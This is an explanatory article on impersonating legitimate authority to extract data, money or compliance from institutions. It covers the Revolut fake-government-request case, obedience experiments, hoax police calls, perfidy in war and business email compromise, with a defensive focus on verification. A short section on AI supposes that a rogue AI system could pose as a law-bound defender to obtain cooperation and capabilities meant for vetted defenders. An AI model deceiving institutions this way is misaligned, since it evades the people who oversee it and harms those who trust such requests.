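# Impersonating legitimate authority to extract cooperation from institutions

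## What it means to borrow authority

In September 2026 Revolut, a British digital bank, confirmed that it had given customers' passport copies, verification selfies and transaction histories to fraudsters who requested them from a genuine government email account, as Martin reported in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (2026). The fraudsters had not broken into the bank, and a spokesperson said its systems and customer funds were unaffected, according to Khaleej Times' *Revolut confirms sensitive customer data breach, falling for fake government requests* (2026).

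Impersonation of authority is a form of fraud in which someone obtains data, money or access by posing as a person whom others are used to obeying, such as a police officer, a tax official, a regulator or a chief executive. Long before impostors stole email accounts, they used uniforms, printed letterheads and confident voices on the telephone. The underlying weakness has changed little. An institution that receives a request sees only signs of authority, such as a badge, an address, a seal or a tone of voice, and people who do not hold the office can obtain or imitate them.

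### Legitimacy, authentication and authorisation

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a person or body to ask for cooperation. People who accept that right comply because they think they ought to, without being forced. Tyler et al. (2015) describe a model of policing that rests on this willing deference and cooperation. It saves the police a great deal of effort, since they could not post an officer at every company that holds useful records. It also allows an impostor with no power to punish anyone to gain cooperation, as long as the other side believes the impostor holds the office.

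Authentication is checking that a requester is who they claim to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* for digital identity defines it more narrowly and technically, as a claimant proving "possession and control" of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to a particular account. The computer tests whether someone controls the authenticator, and people infer from this that the account holder is present. That inference is wrong when someone else has gained control of the authenticator.

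Authorisation means checking that the requester has the legal or organisational power to make this particular request. Inside a company, that might involve a rule about who can approve a payment of a given size. When police want customer data, it often requires legal process, meaning a subpoena, warrant or court order that compels a company to disclose the data.

Legitimacy, authentication and authorisation can each fail while the other two hold. Suppose a detective emails a bank to ask for a customer's passport copy and a year of transactions, in a country where the law requires a court order for such records. If she is a real detective writing from her real account but has no order, authorisation fails. The staff are right to think that the police deserve their help, and right about who she is, but she has no power to demand the records. If she has a valid order but writes from a private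 email address because the police system is down, the bank cannot establish who she is, so authentication fails. If she passes both checks but works for a government that uses its police to hunt its critics, staff may reject her legitimacy and deny that she has any right to their help. The bank might still comply for fear of a penalty, or it might fight the order in court.

"Borrowing" is a fair word for what an impostor does, because the authority is real but belongs to someone else. Bank staff who comply with a fake police request are right to respect the police but mistaken in believing that the police sent it.

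### Four routes to borrowed authority

The easiest way to borrow authority is to copy how it looks or sounds: the letterhead, the uniform, the signature pasted in as a picture, the official manner on the telephone. Which?, the British consumer organisation, describes a business customer who took two calls from a private number. The caller claimed to be from Revolut's fraud team, kept up the pressure and passed him between "departments", and £180,000 left the firm's account in an hour. Because the number was hidden, the customer had little besides the caller's performance to judge by.

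Copying defeats inspection, in which someone looks at a document or listens to a caller and decides whether it seems right. It does not defeat an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a second channel that the requester did not supply, such as a telephone number already on file, because the real police station will know nothing about the case. A copied signature also cannot pass for a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. However, NIST notes that digital signatures do not protect against replay, so a thief who obtains a genuinely signed order can send it again and the signature will still verify.

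Closer inspection helps somewhat. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a warning to companies, recommends looking for doctored logos and signatures, and for legal references that don't fit the supposed sender's country. A foreign police force, for example, would not attach an American subpoena. These checks catch careless forgers, but a forger can read the same warning and correct the mistakes.

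A more careful impostor also imitates the channel through which real requests arrive. One method is to register a lookalike domain, an internet address that resembles a real organisation's, perhaps with one letter changed. Another is to use a false caller number, which makes the recipient's telephone display the number of a bank or a police station. Both are useful in business email compromise (BEC), fraud in which a message that seems to come from an executive, supplier or colleague diverts a payment or data.

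Imitation of this kind gets past a quick look at the sender's address or number. A lookalike domain can also pass SPF and DKIM, automatic tests that mail systems run on incoming messages, if the impostor owns the domain. These tests check that a message came from the domain it names, but not whether that domain belongs to the police.

An institution can catch a lookalike email address by comparing every character with the address it already has on file. It can catch a faked phone number by calling back, because faking a number changes what an incoming call displays but not where an ordinary return call goes. Instead of email, some companies use a request portal, a website where vetted officials log in to submit data requests. A lookalike address won't get an impostor into the portal unless it also fools whoever vets the applicants.

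**Taking over a real account.** A compromised account is a genuine account controlled by someone who is not its owner, so it removes the discrepancy that all of those comparisons look for. International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026) reported that the request to Revolut came from a real government domain and carried valid domain credentials. The technical tests correctly verified the domain, but not the person using the account. If the thief also has the official's portal login, the portal won't stop the request either. A reply asking for confirmation goes to the impostor. The FBI advises companies with suspicions to contact both the sender and the originating authority. When the mailbox is stolen, only contacting the authority helps, and only if the company uses contact details from somewhere other than the message.

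Calling a number on file still works as a check, because someone who has stolen an email account usually doesn't control the phone system as well. Revoking the stolen credential, so that systems no longer accept it, stops further use of the account, but only after someone has noticed the theft.

Checking whether an office is authorised to make a request also works when an attacker has taken over a real account, because a stolen mailbox carries only the powers of the office it belongs to. Italy's interior minister argued that the data requested from Revolut did not fit the office that appeared to be asking, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Revolut*. Punto Informatico's *Caso Revolut* reports that the mailbox belonged to a prefecture, a local arm of the minister's own ministry, and that such requests are a matter for public prosecutors. The minister had an obvious interest in blaming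 the bank, but the check he described is sound and would have worked even if nobody knew the account had been taken over.

**Misuse by a real official.** The last route needs no forgery or theft. A police officer might request the records of a former partner, or of someone a criminal has paid the officer to find, by citing a nonexistent investigation. Every authentication check correctly succeeds, because the officer is who they claim to be. An out-of-band call may even make things worse, because the officer answers and confirms the request.

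That leaves authorisation, which has to cover the request as well as the person. NIST defines "authorize" as a decision to grant access, typically automated by evaluating a person's attributes, but a corrupt officer has the right rank, force and job title. A company can confirm a court order with the court that issued it or require a second official to take responsibility for the request, and a police force can keep logs for an auditor to read afterwards. An officer who is willing to lie to a judge could still obtain a valid order, and the company receiving it would have very little chance of spotting the problem.

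Impostors also combine these methods. The FBI describes a seller who offered both government email accounts and real stolen subpoenas, so that a buyer could send authentic-looking paperwork from a government address.

### Why institutions comply

A telephone call is cheap, so it needs some explaining that organisations hand over sensitive data without making one.

Institutions cooperate partly because they depend on officials. A bank needs the police to pursue the people who steal from it, and it needs its regulators' permission to operate. Even in its warning about false requests, the FBI urges companies to maintain strong relationships with their local FBI office. Most requests are presumably genuine, too. An employee who has processed hundreds of them has learned that messages that appear to come from the police generally do, and treating each one as a likely fraud would be tiresome and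 usually wrong.

Refusal can also be illegal. Under the European Union's e-Evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can send a binding order for data directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider generally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, as Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) explains. Loksa (2026), in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*, puts the possible penalties at up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers can ask for clarification of an incomplete order and can refuse on specified grounds, but they generally have no independent remedy against the order itself. (The rules exclude financial services, so they do not account for what Revolut did.)

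An emergency data request (EDR) is a police request for user data without a court order, on the ground that someone is in immediate danger. The US Code (2010) allows a provider to give information to a governmental entity if the provider "in good faith, believes" that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The statute does not compel disclosure, so a provider can refuse, but refusing carries a moral risk. In December 2023, according to the FBI, criminals sent false requests stating that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company supplied the information. Employees feel pressure to comply because delaying a genuine request of that kind may contribute to a death, and they may never hear about the consequences of granting a false one. The legal test also depends on what the provider believes, and an impostor works to produce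 that belief.

Checking a request also takes time. Ireland is the European base of many technology companies and holds vast quantities of data that may matter to investigations across the EU, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026). An employee at one of these companies may have to decide whether a regional office in another country has the power to ask for a particular kind of record, and then find a telephone number for that office that did not come from the request. Eight hours is enough if someone is on duty at both ends, but it may not be at night or on a public holiday. The FBI says criminals understand this and use urgency to cut the analysis short.

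Time pressure cannot fully explain the failure to check. The impostors corresponded with Revolut for months, according to Mediafax's *Noi detalii despre frauda de la Revolut* (2026), so there was ample time for a telephone call. In Global Security Mag's *Revolut tricked into handing over passports, financial data through fake gov't requests*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says that most financial institutions verify a wire transfer by calling back on a known number, and that nobody releases a six-figure sum merely because the email came from a real domain. He adds that a bank can reverse a wire but cannot undo the leak of a passport. If he is right about ordinary practice, the time a call takes explains less than it seems to. A likelier explanation is that banks have long treated payments as a target for thieves and requests from the authorities as paperwork.

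### The question about AI

The same problem matters in a debate about dangerous AI. A rogue AI system pursues goals its developers and operators have not approved. A law-bound defender is a person, agency or AI system that protects others within legal limits and answers for what it does. Those limits put the defender at a disadvantage because it has to wait for permission and stay out of systems it has no right to enter, while a rogue system does neither.

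One argument for optimism is that legitimacy makes up for this, because law-bound defenders receive cooperation that rogue systems cannot get. Companies can share records of attacks with them, hosting firms can shut down accounts at their request, and courts can issue orders in their support. AI developers can admit them to a verified-defender programme, which gives vetted security workers access to AI capabilities withheld from the public. A rogue system would have to steal these things, buy them or do without them.

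The argument assumes that the cooperation reaches the defender. But institutions can act only on evidence that a request comes from a defender, so a rogue system that could produce that evidence might get the same cooperation by posing as a defender.

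## Experiments, telephone hoaxes and false uniforms, 1963 to 2014

Long before anyone sent a fake police email, psychologists staged impersonations to measure how readily people comply with apparent authority. A schoolteacher played a scientist, a research assistant dressed as a guard, and a researcher telephoned hospital wards posing as a doctor whom nobody there had met. The share who complied ranged from about one in ten to nearly all, depending on the circumstances. Institutions can change many of these circumstances, so the circumstances matter more to them than any single famous percentage.

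### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50 who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale University. Each man drew a slip of paper to decide whether he would be the "teacher" or the "learner", but both slips read "Teacher". The learner was an accomplice, a 47-year-old accountant, whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in an adjoining room. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and gave him what appeared to be an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The machine, which never actually shocked the learner, had 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".

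Milgram took care to make the props look authentic. Precision engravers made the instrument panel, which carried a manufacturer's name and town, and each participant received a real 45-volt shock beforehand. A high school biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. When a participant hesitated, he gave up to four scripted replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the participant still refused.

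At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen men refused at some later point, and the other 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would do so. Many of the men complied despite evident discomfort, sweating, trembling and stuttering as they went on.

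That was one of 23 versions that Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results of all 23 from his handwritten data sheets. Eight of them bear on impersonation.

| Version | Set-up | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice feedback (baseline) | Experimenter in the room, learner crying out next door | 25 of 40 |
| No experimenter | Experimenter leaves, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
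| Authority from afar | Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Teacher in charge | Experimenter leaves, and a supposed fellow volunteer sets the shocks | 11 of 20 |
| Good/bad experimenter | Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Group pressure to disobey | Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Non-trigger position | Participant reads the words, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
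| Carte blanche | Participant chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

Textbooks usually describe the version with the telephone number as orders given by telephone. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* puts obedience at 23% when the researcher gave orders by phone. To separate the effect of distance from everything else that Milgram changed, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome when the others are held constant. The coefficient for the experimenter's absence was −1.14, which means the odds of full obedience were about a third (e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32) of what they would have been with the experimenter present. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that researchers at SWPS University in Poland reached a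 similar conclusion, but they were revisiting the same experiment, so this isn't much of an independent confirmation.

Taken alone, the result suggests that orders given by telephone have little power, but the rest of the table is less reassuring for institutions. Obedience was highest among people who only read out the words while someone else pressed the switch. Office work is often divided in a similar way, with one employee receiving a request, another retrieving the file and a third sending it. Among people under orders, obedience was lowest when somebody else in the room objected. Full obedience fell to 10% when two colleagues refused and to 20% when a second authority contradicted the first.

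Milgram's data provide little evidence on whether a title matters. In a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, away from the Yale campus, 19 of 40 people obeyed, and the regression found no reliable effect of the setting. When a supposed fellow volunteer took charge, 11 of 20 people continued to the end. The regression estimated slightly higher obedience to a person without scientific standing, but Haslam, Loughnan and Perry suspect this is a by-product of overlapping conditions. Only two small versions of the experiment tested this, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

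### Did the participants obey?

Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, worked through the experiment's archive at Yale. The tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four set replies, and the records suggest that many participants doubted the set-up. Their doubts could weaken the famous result more than the experimenter's departures from the script, because a participant who suspects that the learner is acting has no reason to stop. But when Milgram asked participants how painful the last shocks had been, on a scale that ended at 14, the average answer was 13.42, which supports the view that they believed the shocks were real. People who have just pressed the switches may not be frank about what they believed, whether they report belief or doubt.

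A psychology textbook from Macmillan also notes that scholars who examined Milgram's archive found less thorough debriefing and more distress than he had suggested. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical work by Russell, who concluded that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of compliance. If so, 65% is the rate a skilled designer could obtain after practice, and shouldn't be read as the rate at which ordinary people obey ordinary orders. It may be a fair guide to what a practised fraudster can obtain, since fraudsters also adjust their procedures.

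The basic effect persists. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment that stopped at 150 volts, a much milder demand than the original. In the standard condition, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches.

Researchers have also disputed Milgram's explanation of why people went on. He came to believe that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead propose "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter and think his project worthwhile. In earlier work with Joanne Smith, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly a participant would identify with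 each side in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment, and compared these ratings with the obedience rates. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, then restaged five versions with 14 professional actors who had immersed themselves in characters, and interviewed them afterwards about their identification with the experimenter and the learner. With only 14 participants, all of them actors, the study provides weak evidence about the public.

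Milgram's own interviews give some support to both theories. *The Perils of Obedience* describes a social worker who explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it", which is close to a definition of engaged followership. A bare command failed with a medical technician, who was told that she had no other choice, replied that she was there of her own free will, and stopped. The other theory fits an unemployed man of about fifty who demanded to know who would accept responsibility, heard that the experimenter would, and continued to 450 volts.

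The two theories point to different weaknesses in an institution. If the agentic state explains compliance, an impostor needs to relieve the employee of responsibility, and the remedy is to make a named employee answerable for each disclosure. If engaged followership explains it, an impostor needs a cause that the employee already supports, such as catching a thief or finding a missing child. Training employees to resist bullying would then address the wrong problem, because they do not feel bullied. *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues that science is open to misuse because it does so much good. The same argument applies to the police, so a well-run police force might be more useful to an impostor than a despised one.

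### A guard's uniform in the street

Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, tested pedestrians who, unlike Milgram's participants, had not agreed to take part in a study. An experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped them and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. The first experiment involved 153 pedestrians and a second involved 48, according to *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, a Save My Exams revision guide.

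People complied more with the guard than with the civilian or the milkman, but secondary accounts differ on how much more. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives 38% for the guard, 19% for the civilian and 14% for the milkman. Lead Apparel's *Respect My Authority!* gives 82%, 36% and 64%, respectively, for the paper bag request. These are weak sources on a psychology experiment, since one is a menswear blog and the other a clothing vendor, and they differ on whether the milkman got more compliance than the civilian. In both accounts, though, the guard got roughly twice the civilian's compliance.

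In the second experiment, Bickman tested why pedestrians obeyed the guard by varying whether he kept watching them after asking them to give the dime. If they feared a penalty, they should have complied less when nobody was watching, but surveillance made no difference. Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely rested on legitimacy.

A security guard has no power to make a passer-by give money to a stranger. Authorisation, as defined earlier, failed completely, and the pedestrians either did not notice or did not care because only ten cents was at stake. When Bickman gave college students questionnaires, they saw no more power or legitimacy in the guard than in the milkman or the civilian. Yale students had been similarly wrong about Milgram's experiment. An institution that asks its staff how they would handle a doubtful request will probably get answers that are too favourable.

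### Doctors on the telephone

Charles Hofling's 1966 hospital study comes closer to the position of a bank employee, because its subjects were doing their jobs and had something to lose. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, calling himself Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of the drug Astroten, whose label set a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a great hurry and would sign the paperwork when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

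Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. Any of four facts should have stopped them: the nurse did not know the caller, hospital rules forbade medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the limit printed on the box. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. In another hospital, 31 of 33 nurses and student nurses who read about the situation said they would have refused, though most were students and none had a doctor waiting on the phone.

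Afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed the excessive dose. The others had noticed but assumed the doctor had his reasons. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses objected. Breaking a rule exposes an impostor only where real officials follow it, and real doctors broke the rule against telephone orders all the time, so the call did not seem suspicious.

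In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses. This time the nurses knew the drug, Valium, well, were free to talk to colleagues, and knew the physician whose name the caller used. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

All three changes were made at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the drop in compliance, as Simply Psychology points out. But using the name of a known physician should have made the impersonation more convincing. If nurses had been relying on the caller's identity, compliance should have risen or at least held steady. Instead, it fell from 95% to 11%. The other two changes, which let the nurses recognise a dangerous dose of Valium and ask someone about it, are therefore the likeliest explanation. It is also possible that the nurses knew the physician well enough to think the order out of character or the voice wrong. Both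 samples are too small to establish a precise rate, but the gap is far too wide to put down to chance.

This is the most useful result in the literature for institutions. It suggests that an employee who can judge a request on its merits may resist an impostor even if she hasn't identified him as one. A clerk who knows which offices may ask for which records is like the nurse with the Valium, while one facing an unfamiliar foreign form late at night is like the nurse with the Astroten. Much modern legal process must be just as unfamiliar to the people who receive it.

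JoVE attributes the drop in compliance in Rank and Jacobson's study to the opportunity to consult colleagues, but the study's design can't prove this. Being able to consult also doesn't always prevent compliance. In a simulation that Delaloye and colleagues ran in 2020, an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and half of the teams followed it. According to Simply Psychology, the teams that complied tended to be those whose members challenged one another poorly and whose false senior behaved more hierarchically. A second employee adds very little protection if their role is to approve whatever the first has done.

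General awareness of fraud may not help much either. Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu (2022), in *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace*, reviewed research on how fraudsters manipulate people and found that just knowing that cyber threats exist did not appear to make people less susceptible. Expertise did reduce susceptibility to fraudulent messages, but the evidence on scams was mixed. One study they reviewed suggested that knowledge of the particular field can make a person more vulnerable, perhaps by making them more confident. They also warn that most writing about face-to-face deception is anecdotal.

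### The restaurant calls

From the mid-1990s to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of fast-food restaurants and shops in the United States to detain and strip-search employees or customers he accused of theft. American press reports counted about 70 such calls in some 30 states, many to small towns.

The case that brought the calls to national attention took place on 9 April 2004 at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. An assistant manager took the call and held an 18-year-old employee in the restaurant's office for more than three hours. She searched the employee, took away her clothes and brought in her own fiancé to keep watch when she had to return to the counter. He sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions.

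The staff could have discovered the hoax by hanging up and dialling the local police station on its published number, or by insisting that an officer come to the restaurant, as normally happens when the police suspect someone of theft. More simply, they could have considered whether the request was lawful. No police officer of any rank has the power to have a restaurant manager strip-search a colleague, whether the officer asks by telephone or in person.

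The caller also claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. After the fiancé left, the assistant manager asked a maintenance worker to take his place. He refused to follow the caller's instructions and told her that something was wrong. She then telephoned the manager, who had been asleep at home and had not spoken to any police officer. The deception had lasted more than three hours before this call exposed it in a few minutes. The call was an out-of-band check, like the callbacks that companies now make before large payments.

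The maintenance worker's refusal resembles the version of Milgram's experiment in which fellow teachers refused. He also arrived late, so he met the whole situation at once and could see what it was. The assistant manager had agreed to a small request first and then to a series of worse ones, much as Milgram's teachers raised the shock in steps of 15 volts. This difference is an argument for giving the second review of a request to someone who took no part in the first.

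The fiancé pleaded guilty and went to prison, and the assistant manager received probation for unlawful imprisonment. Police traced the call to Florida and arrested a prison guard there. A Kentucky jury acquitted him in 2006, and no court has convicted anyone of making the calls.

The employee sued McDonald's, and in 2007 a jury awarded her $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers argued mainly that McDonald's, which had dealt with earlier hoaxes at its restaurants and lawsuits arising from them, had failed to warn local staff adequately. The company blamed the caller and the people who had followed his instructions, and said that its rules did not allow such searches. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009), the Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld the employee's award. The jury had also awarded damages to the assistant manager, reasoning that a warning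 would have protected her too, but the appeal court reduced her punitive damages to $400,000.

That second award reflects a sensible view of who knew about the calls, though it seems strange at first given what she had done. An assistant manager in a town of that size would have seen the call as a unique event, while the head office knew it was one of a series and was the only party that could tell the restaurants how the calls typically went. A rule in a manual did not convey that. The obedience experiments give some reason to agree with the jury, because if most people in a position will comply, an institution that has seen the trick before cannot rely on each new employee to recognize it alone.

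### False uniforms in war

On 20 January 2007, about a dozen gunmen drove to a government compound in Karbala, south of Baghdad, where American soldiers were meeting Iraqi officials to plan security for a religious festival. The US military said the attackers wore American-style uniforms, carried American-type weapons and travelled in the kind of sport utility vehicles that foreign officials used, and that some spoke English. Iraqi guards let the convoy through their checkpoints. The gunmen killed one American soldier at the compound, abducted four others and shot them during the getaway. The US military later blamed an Iraqi militia with Iranian support.

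Nearly every convoy that looked American was American, just as nearly every police request an employee processes is genuine, but the checkpoint guards had much less time to decide. Guards who hold up an armed convoy also take a personal risk. These guards could judge only by what they saw and heard, and the attackers had copied all of it. Advance notice of genuine convoys, or a password that changed each day, would have given them a check that the attackers could not pass by buying or sewing a disguise.

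Death squads in Iraq had been abducting and killing people while dressed as police, and police clothing was easy to buy in the markets. In October 2006, the Interior Ministry began issuing the National Police, a paramilitary force, with uniforms in a digital camouflage pattern meant to be difficult to copy, like the security printing on banknotes.

The new uniforms could not solve the whole problem, because some of the killers in police uniforms were real police officers. Militias had infiltrated the Interior Ministry's forces, and their members received the new uniforms too. In November 2006, gunmen dressed as police commandos abducted scores of people from a Higher Education Ministry building in Baghdad, and the authorities detained several senior police officers over the abduction. A uniform that nobody can forge may help a corrupt officer, since the public has more reason to trust it.

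### The rule against perfidy

The law of war allows much deception but forbids a specific part of it. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states.

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as an act that leads the adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, and that is intended to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, and pretending to be wounded, a civilian or a member of the United Nations' staff in order to get close enough to attack. The article expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, because these mislead an enemy without exploiting the protection he must give.

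Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other recognised protective emblems, including the flag of truce. It also forbids any use of the United Nations emblem without permission. Article 39 forbids using the flags or uniforms of neutral states in a conflict, or using those of the enemy while attacking or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. It does not change the existing rules on spying.

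The Karbala attackers plainly broke the principle in Article 39 by wearing the enemy's uniform during an attack. It is more debatable whether they also committed perfidy, because an Iraqi guard who sees an American uniform thinks he is looking at an ally, and being an ally is not a protected status under the law of war. The treaty did not strictly govern the case, because the United States has signed but never ratified it, Iraq joined only in 2010, and by 2007 the fighting was mostly between governments and armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law contains similar prohibitions for such conflicts.

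These rules put the side that keeps them at a disadvantage. A commander who obeys them may not send soldiers forward in an ambulance to gain surprise, as an enemy who ignores them might. He must also keep respecting ambulances after the enemy has misused one. He may act against a vehicle that is taking part in hostilities, normally after a warning, but he may not treat every red cross as fake from then on.

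A side that respects protective signs gets something in return, though not always from the enemy who cheats. The signs are valuable only while soldiers believe them, so every false surrender makes the next real one more dangerous, including for fighters from the group that faked it. This risk restrains armies that expect to need doctors and truces later, but it does very little to restrain attackers who expect to die or whose own people never use the sign they are abusing.

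### What impersonation costs the people impersonated

Perfidy under Article 37 covers killing, injuring and capturing, which leaves considerable latitude for impersonation to gather information. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used that latitude in 2011 in Abbottabad, the Pakistani town where it suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign, hoping to obtain DNA from children in the suspected house and compare it with that of bin Laden's relatives. Because the doctor and the vaccine were genuine and only the purpose was false, the scheme was closer to a real official's misuse of his position than to a disguise. By most accounts, the campaign did not obtain the DNA.

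American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, and *The Guardian* revealed the vaccination scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban and allied groups had long told people that vaccinators were spies and that vaccines were a Western plot. They could now cite a real case of vaccination being used for spying.

The damage would be hard to measure from national totals. Pakistan's recorded polio cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012 and then rose to 306 in 2014, a pattern consistent with many explanations. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, instead compared children born early enough to have their vaccinations before the disclosure with children born later, in districts with more and with less electoral support for Islamist parties. They used this support to measure sympathy for Islamist groups, and reasoned that the news, and the propaganda built on it, would have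 more influence where people already held that sympathy.

The design, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in vaccination between older and younger children in districts with strong Islamist support and subtracts the corresponding change in districts with weak support. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a vaccine shortage, cancels out. The result is an estimate of the disclosure's effect, provided that vaccination in the two kinds of district would otherwise have moved in parallel.

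Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20% for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. (One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a district with average support and one with distinctly high support.) That is a large effect for the exposure of one operation in one town, and it harmed children whose parents had nothing to do with bin Laden.

The estimate may understate or overstate the harm done by the ruse. If the news put parents off vaccination equally everywhere, the subtraction would remove that part of the harm, and the true figure would be higher. The estimate also combines the effect of the ruse with that of the Taliban's campaign to exploit it, and no one can say how many parents the same campaign would have persuaded without a real ruse to cite. Militant leaders banned polio vaccination in parts of the tribal areas in 2012, and gunmen began killing vaccination workers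 that December. Some of the later fall in vaccination may therefore have come from parents' and health workers' fear of violence, whatever they believed about the CIA.

Even so, this is a rare measurement of how impersonation harms the real officials who are later turned away. Most accounts leave this harm out, though banks count the money that an impostor takes and hospitals can count the wrong doses. The harm was probably unusually large after the CIA scheme because the story was famous and true, and an organised enemy of the vaccinators had every reason to repeat it. A fake police email to a technology company will seldom have all three features.

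The deans of a dozen American public health schools protested to President Obama in January 2013. In May 2014 his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 not to use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations. The order applied only to the CIA, and parents in Pakistan could not check whether the agency was following it.

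## Fake executives and payment fraud, 2013 to 2026

Two economists used vaccination records to measure the harm from one impersonation in Pakistan. Payment fraud is easier to measure, because each success moves a known sum from one bank account to another. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from the public, has published enough yearly totals for business email compromise (BEC) to show how the fraud has changed.

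In 2013 the fraud typically began when criminals hacked or imitated the email account of a chief executive or finance chief and told staff to wire money, according to the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report*. Criminals later posed as suppliers, lawyers and people involved in house sales. Some asked for gift cards or for employees' tax forms. By 2019 the FBI was receiving more complaints about payroll fraud, in which a criminal posing as an employee emails the human resources department and asks for the employee's salary to go into a new account.

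A message from a fake chief executive works much like the telephone call from "Dr Smith" to the night nurses, because in both a junior person hears from a senior one who is in a hurry. A fake supplier relies on a supplier's accepted right to be paid instead of on rank. The customer really does owe the money, and the only false detail is the account number.

### How an invoice goes astray

Criminals often take over an email account and read its legitimate messages to make their own requests sound realistic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Business Email Compromise Costs $55bn Over a Decade*. They learn who pays whom, how much and when, then write from the stolen account, or an imitation of it, when a message about payment would seem normal. Once the money arrives, they move it on. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) lists banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong as frequent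 intermediate stops, and reports growth in payments sent straight to accounts held for payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges.

The following example is invented, but its steps follow those public descriptions. A building firm owes a supplier $240,000 for steel.

| Date | What happens | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | An employee of the supplier types her email password into a fake login page | A second login factor, so that the password alone does not open the mailbox |
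| 3 to 17 June | The thief reads her mail and learns what the builder owes, who pays it and when | An alert to the supplier about logins from an unfamiliar place |
| 18 June | The supplier emails the real invoice. An hour later the thief replies from the same mailbox with a "corrected" copy that has new bank details | A call to the supplier on a number from the original contract |
| 19 June | A clerk at the builder changes the supplier's details in the payment system | A colleague who compares the new account with earlier payments and asks about the change |
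| 30 June | The clerk and a manager approve the payment, and the bank sends $240,000 | A check that the name on the account is the supplier's |
| 1 July | The account holder sends $150,000 to Hong Kong and $60,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange | A question from the receiving bank about what the money is for |
| 14 July | The supplier asks where its money is | A recall, which can now reach only the remaining $30,000 |

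Timing makes the fraud much easier. On 18 June the clerk is expecting a message about this invoice, so a correction looks routine. The supplier doesn't expect its money until the end of the month and allows some days for delay, so the thief has two weeks after the payment before anyone complains.

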